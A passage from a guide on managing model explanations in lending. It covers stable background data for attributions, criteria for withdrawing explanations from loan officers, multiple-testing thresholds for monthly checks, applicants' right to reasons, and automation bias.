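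The background data must stay fixed for these comparisons. If the lender used the new applicants as the background data instead, the attributions for someone with both problems would fall from 0.21 to 0.17 for the missed payment and from 0.16 to 0.13 for the debt, even though neither the model nor that applicant had changed.

### When to withdraw an explanation

The lender should decide in advance what would make it stop showing explanations to officers. Reasonable criteria include:

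- Officers accept more of the model's mistakes with the explanation than without it, by more than the agreed limit.
- The holdout has reached its planned size, and explanations have improved neither decisions nor speed.
- The leading feature changes between repeated runs for more than an agreed share of cases.
- Officers repeatedly treat attributions as advice about what applicants should change.
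- The model, background data or software has changed, and the new attributions have not yet passed the original checks. In this case a temporary suspension is enough.

Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the lender should use a stricter threshold, such as 0.4% for each test. It can still suspend an explanation immediately if it finds a serious error.

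If the lender removes explanations from officers' screens, it must still give applicants reasons, so it still has to compute and store whatever its notices require. Removing them may not cure automation bias, since officers can follow a wrong score without any explanation. *From model failure to system harm* mentions withholding some of the AI's recommendations as another remedy. The lender could test this by hiding the score for a random share of the applications where the model is least reliable.
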